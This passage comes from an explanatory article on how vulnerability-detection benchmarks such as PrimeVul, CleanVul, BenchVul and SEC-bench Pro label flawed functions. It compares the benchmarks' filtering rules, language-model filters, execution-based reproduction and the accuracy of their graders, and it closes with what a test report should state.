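For PrimeVul, Ding and colleagues label a function "vulnerable" if it meets at least one of these conditions:

1. It is the only function that a security-related commit changed.
2. The NVD's description of the flaw names the function.
3. The NVD's description names the function's file, and the commit changed no other function in that file.

If no function in a commit qualifies, they leave out the whole commit. Otherwise, they label as "safe" the repaired version and the functions that the commit didn't change.

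A program can apply these rules to thousands of commits with very little effort. PrimeVul has about one vulnerable function per commit, compared with 2.5 in DiverseVul. The rules remove most unrelated and supporting edits, because those edits usually appear in commits that change several functions. The first condition can't detect a wrong commit, though. If an ordinary bug fix was collected as a security fix and changes only one function, that function is wrongly labeled vulnerable.

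The rules would exclude the Zstandard flaw. Its fix changed four functions, and the NVD's description names neither a function nor a file, so the rules would drop ZSTD_buildCTable along with the three mislabelled functions. They exclude most flaws that developers fixed by changing several functions. A review agent's ability to follow code from one function to another should be especially useful for these flaws, so PrimeVul is a poor test of that ability.

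### Filtering with a language model

PrimeVul's rules work best when a flaw has an NVD description. CleanVul's method doesn't need one, so Li et al. could start from GitHub commits selected by keyword. Such searches also return some commits unrelated to security, such as one whose message mentioned an "attack" but which changed the rules for besieging towns in a computer game.

Li et al. first sorted 136 changes that weren't security fixes. About 41% were to test code, and 38% were ordinary bug fixes or new features. Most of the rest supported a repair elsewhere. Their filter therefore discards test code, which it recognises from file and function names. The language model then scores each remaining change from 0 to 4, using the old and new versions of the function, the commit message and the other functions changed in the same commit.

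GPT-4 did best of five models tested on changes that researchers had labelled by hand, with an F1 of 0.82. The newer GPT-4o reached 0.75 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.71. GPT-4's F1 fell to 0.78 when it wasn't shown the other changed functions, and to 0.75 when it gave a yes-or-no answer instead of a score. The hand labels were also uncertain, since agreement between pairs of researchers had a kappa of only 0.68.

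A higher minimum score gives cleaner data but loses real fixes:

| Minimum score | Functions kept | Real fixes among them | Estimated share of all real fixes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26,549 | 43.1% | 93% |
| 3 | 8,203 | 90.6% | 60% |
| 4 | 6,371 | 97.3% | 50% |

The last column is calculated as if 28.7% of the original 43,029 changes were real fixes, the share found in the hand-checked sample. On that assumption, the filter would discard about two in five real fixes at the usual minimum of 3. Many of these are probably subtle edits or silent fixes with uninformative messages.

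A test set that contains only changes a language model recognised as security fixes could be too easy for other language models. If the tested model makes similar mistakes to the model that selected the changes, it may also get credit for agreeing with wrong labels. The effect may be small, because recognising a repair with the commit message available is much easier than finding the flaw in the old code. A tester could measure the effect by checking a sample of the rejected changes by hand and running the tested model on the real vulnerabilities among them.

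### Checking every pair by hand

BenchVul covers MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weakness types, with 50 vulnerable functions and their repaired versions for each type. Li, Bui and colleagues merged seven datasets, including BigVul, PrimeVul and CleanVul, removed duplicates and used a language model to discard unrelated changes. One researcher then checked every remaining candidate. Seven researchers reviewed a random sample of 275 final pairs and judged 253 correct.

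Giving each vulnerability type equal weight stops the common ones from dominating the score. In the merged data, the most common of the 25 types had 166 times as many examples as the rarest, hard-coded credentials. That type had only 21 examples, so at least 29 of the 50 that BenchVul includes for it must be artificial. To produce such examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet invents an application, writes a flawed function for it and repairs the flaw. GPT-4o and a human reviewer then check the result.

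Artificial examples may also give a model a shortcut. Li, Bui and colleagues trained UniXcoder on real code, then added to the training data 100 artificial vulnerabilities of each type, made with the same generator as BenchVul's artificial functions. The model's accuracy on BenchVul rose from 76.7% to 87.4%, and from 60% to 83% on hard-coded credentials. It may have learned more about rare flaws, but it may also have learned how the generator writes code. Separate scores for BenchVul's real and artificial functions would help distinguish these explanations.

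BenchVul is also unusual in requiring that each flaw be understandable from a single function. Risse and colleagues couldn't identify any of their 151 confirmed vulnerabilities from the function alone. Either BenchVul contains a rare kind of flaw, or its reviewers accepted code that merely looks dangerous when read on its own, or both.

*From Lab to Reality* (2025) describes VentiVul, a hand-checked test set. Its builders went through recent CVEs for selected projects in date order and confirmed each fix and affected function. They also kept the other functions in the same files, so vulnerable functions remain rare and the false alarm rate is more realistic. However, those other functions are only assumed to be safe.

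### What a test run can prove

Running the code can provide evidence that reading it can't. A test like Zhang and Chen's gives the vulnerable and fixed versions the same input. If only the vulnerable version fails, the input has exposed a real defect and the fix has changed how the program responds to that input. When a fix changes several functions, as in the Zstandard case, the tester also needs a trace that connects the failure to one of them.

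The method favours memory errors in C and C++ because a general-purpose check already exists for them. AddressSanitizer can detect a write past the end of a buffer without information about the program's purpose. A test that accepts only crashes leaves out authorisation flaws, which may produce a normal reply that goes to the wrong person. To detect such a flaw, the tester has to create user accounts, decide what each user may see and check the replies against those rules.

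Setting up the program can also be difficult. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) reports that agents reproduced 63% of the prototype pollution flaws it tested in JavaScript libraries. They did much worse on cross-site scripting, where an attacker's script runs in another user's browser, partly because those tests needed databases and several connected services. In *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025), a system of agents reproduced 428 of 841 CVEs. Many of the failures involved web applications with too little information about the flaw or how to install the program. The agents couldn't build any of the vulnerable versions of Discourse, a forum program, because the installation instructions were on an outside site they couldn't open.

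Test builders can include flaws that don't cause crashes by writing a specific check for each one. *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses agents to write two sets of tests for every CVE. One set confirms that the program still works normally, and the other must detect the vulnerability before the fix and pass afterwards. The agents can build complete web applications, such as a WordPress site with its database.

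Luo and colleagues tried this on 454 CVEs published between May and December 2025, and 66.2% of the reproductions passed a manual check. The success rate on all CVEs would be lower, because they had selected CVEs that looked reproducible, favouring those with a public exploit or patch and marking down those that needed special hardware or closed software.

The tests also determine what counts as a successful repair. For CVE-2021-21384, human experts wrote a repair that blocked an attack using Unix-style file paths. The agents' tests also used Windows-style paths, so the same repaired program could be labeled "safe" under the experts' tests and "vulnerable" under the agents'.

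Time and cost are becoming less of an obstacle to reproducing flaws. Reproductions in CVE-Factory took an average of 48 minutes, compared with the 5 to 24 hours that experts report. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) gives an average cost of $4.0 to $4.7 per Linux kernel flaw, including failed attempts. A test builder can now afford to run the code for hundreds of flaws, but the test set will still over-represent those that agents can reproduce.

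### Wrong verdicts from running code

Execution can also produce wrong results. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 344 known flaws in the Linux kernel and the JavaScript engines of Chrome (V8) and Firefox (SpiderMonkey). Each agent gets the relevant source files and the type of flaw, and has 90 minutes to write a proof of concept that triggers the flaw.

A common grading rule accepts a proof of concept if it crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the fixed version. Lee and colleagues compared this strict rule with a looser one that accepts any crash of the vulnerable version, and with a language-model judge that also reads the results from the fixed and latest versions. The table compares each grader with the researchers' final verdicts. The totals for all runs are sums of their published counts.

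| Grader | GPT-5.5 on Linux: credited | Wrongly credited | Missed | All runs: credited | Wrongly credited | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash | 116 | 10 | 0 | 581 | 117 | 0 |
| Strict rule | 52 | 2 | 56 | 289 | 29 | 204 |
| Model judge | 102 | 3 | 7 | 455 | 4 | 13 |
| Researchers' verdict | 106 | – | – | 464 | – | – |

The strict rule missed 56 of GPT-5.5's 106 valid Linux solutions. It would have cut the model's success rate on the 137 Linux flaws from 77% to 38%.

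A valid proof of concept can fail the strict rule because the fixed version still crashes for another reason. For CVE-2023-31248, GPT-5.5's input caused the expected memory error in the kernel's firewall code. The fixed version no longer had that flaw, but the input reached a related bug and crashed it. The latest version, which included later fixes, rejected the input without crashing. In other cases, the fixed version stopped with a harmless error code, or the test system failed.

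Adding the latest version to the strict rule doesn't solve the problem. Lee and colleagues tried accepting any proof of concept that crashed the vulnerable version but didn't crash at least one of the fixed and latest versions. This rule wrongly credited 61 solutions across all runs. In one V8 case, the proof of concept crashed the vulnerable and fixed versions but not the latest one, so the rule would accept it even though it triggered a different kind of failure from the target.

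The model judge avoids many of these errors by checking whether the crash matches the target's source file and type of error. All its mistakes were on Linux. Crash reports from the two JavaScript engines identify an exact file and line, which makes matching easier. The judge's measured accuracy may be slightly too high, because the researchers determined the correct answers by reviewing its verdicts.

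A crash also proves little about security if an attacker couldn't create the same conditions. In an earlier version of the test, every Linux proof of concept ran with administrator rights. GPT-5.5 had 73 successes on flaws that an ordinary user should be able to trigger, but 49 failed when the researchers reran them without those rights.

SEC-bench Pro also includes a flaw only if its original proof of concept crashed the vulnerable version but not the fixed one. This excludes flaws whose original input still causes a related crash after the fix. The Linux part is further restricted to three classes of memory error.

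### Cleaner labels or easier flaws?

Removing doubtful cases can change a score even if every label was correct. Suppose a detector finds 70% of the flaws that developers fixed by changing one function and 30% of those they fixed by changing several. On a test with equal numbers of each, its recall is 50%. If the builders keep only the first kind, recall rises to 70%, although the detector is no better.

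BenchVul shows how large this selection effect might be. When Li, Bui and colleagues trained UniXcoder on PrimeVul, it was 54.9% accurate on PrimeVul pairs kept out of training and 70.6% accurate on BenchVul's C and C++ functions. Guessing would give 50% on both. About 90% of the labels in each dataset are correct, so label noise can't explain much of the 16-point gap. BenchVul's flaws are probably easier to recognise from a single function, since its builders selected them for this. The version trained on BigVul was less accurate on BenchVul's C and C++ functions (55.2%) than on BigVul (77.6%).

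A tester can separate part of this effect using a detector's stored predictions. Let *A* be all the functions in the original test and *K* the ones that remain after cleaning. The change in score is

*S*new(*K*) − *S*old(*A*) = [*S*new(*K*) − *S*old(*K*)] + [*S*old(*K*) − *S*old(*A*)]

where "old" and "new" refer to the labels used for scoring. The first bracket is the effect of correcting labels on the same functions. The second is the effect of removing functions. PrimeVul's rules remove doubtful functions instead of relabelling them, so most of their effect falls in the second bracket.

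That second effect still has two causes, because the removed functions include both wrong labels and real flaws that were hard to verify. Zhang and Chen, for example, left 8,520 of their 35,849 functions unresolved and excluded them from the corrected data. To separate the causes, a tester would have to investigate a sample of the removed functions and score the detector on the real flaws among them. If the detector does much worse on those than on the flaws that remain, its score on the cleaned test overstates its ability.

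### What a test report should state

Readers need five pieces of information to interpret a score:

- The source of the labels, including how many cases the builders removed, for what reasons, and whether a language model wrote or filtered any of the answers.
- The error rate found in an audit, with the sample size and a 95% interval. "Vulnerable" and "safe" labels need separate figures, and if nobody has audited the safe ones, the report should say so.
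- The definition of "vulnerable". It should cover functions that call flawed code, defects unrelated to the CVE, and the access an attacker is assumed to have.
- The rule for matching an answer to a known flaw. For a written finding, this might be the file, the weakness type or the full explanation. For a proof of concept, the report should name the versions tested and the result required on each.
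- The treatment of findings that match no known flaw. The report should give their number and state whether they count as false alarms. If someone checked a sample, it should also give the share that proved real.
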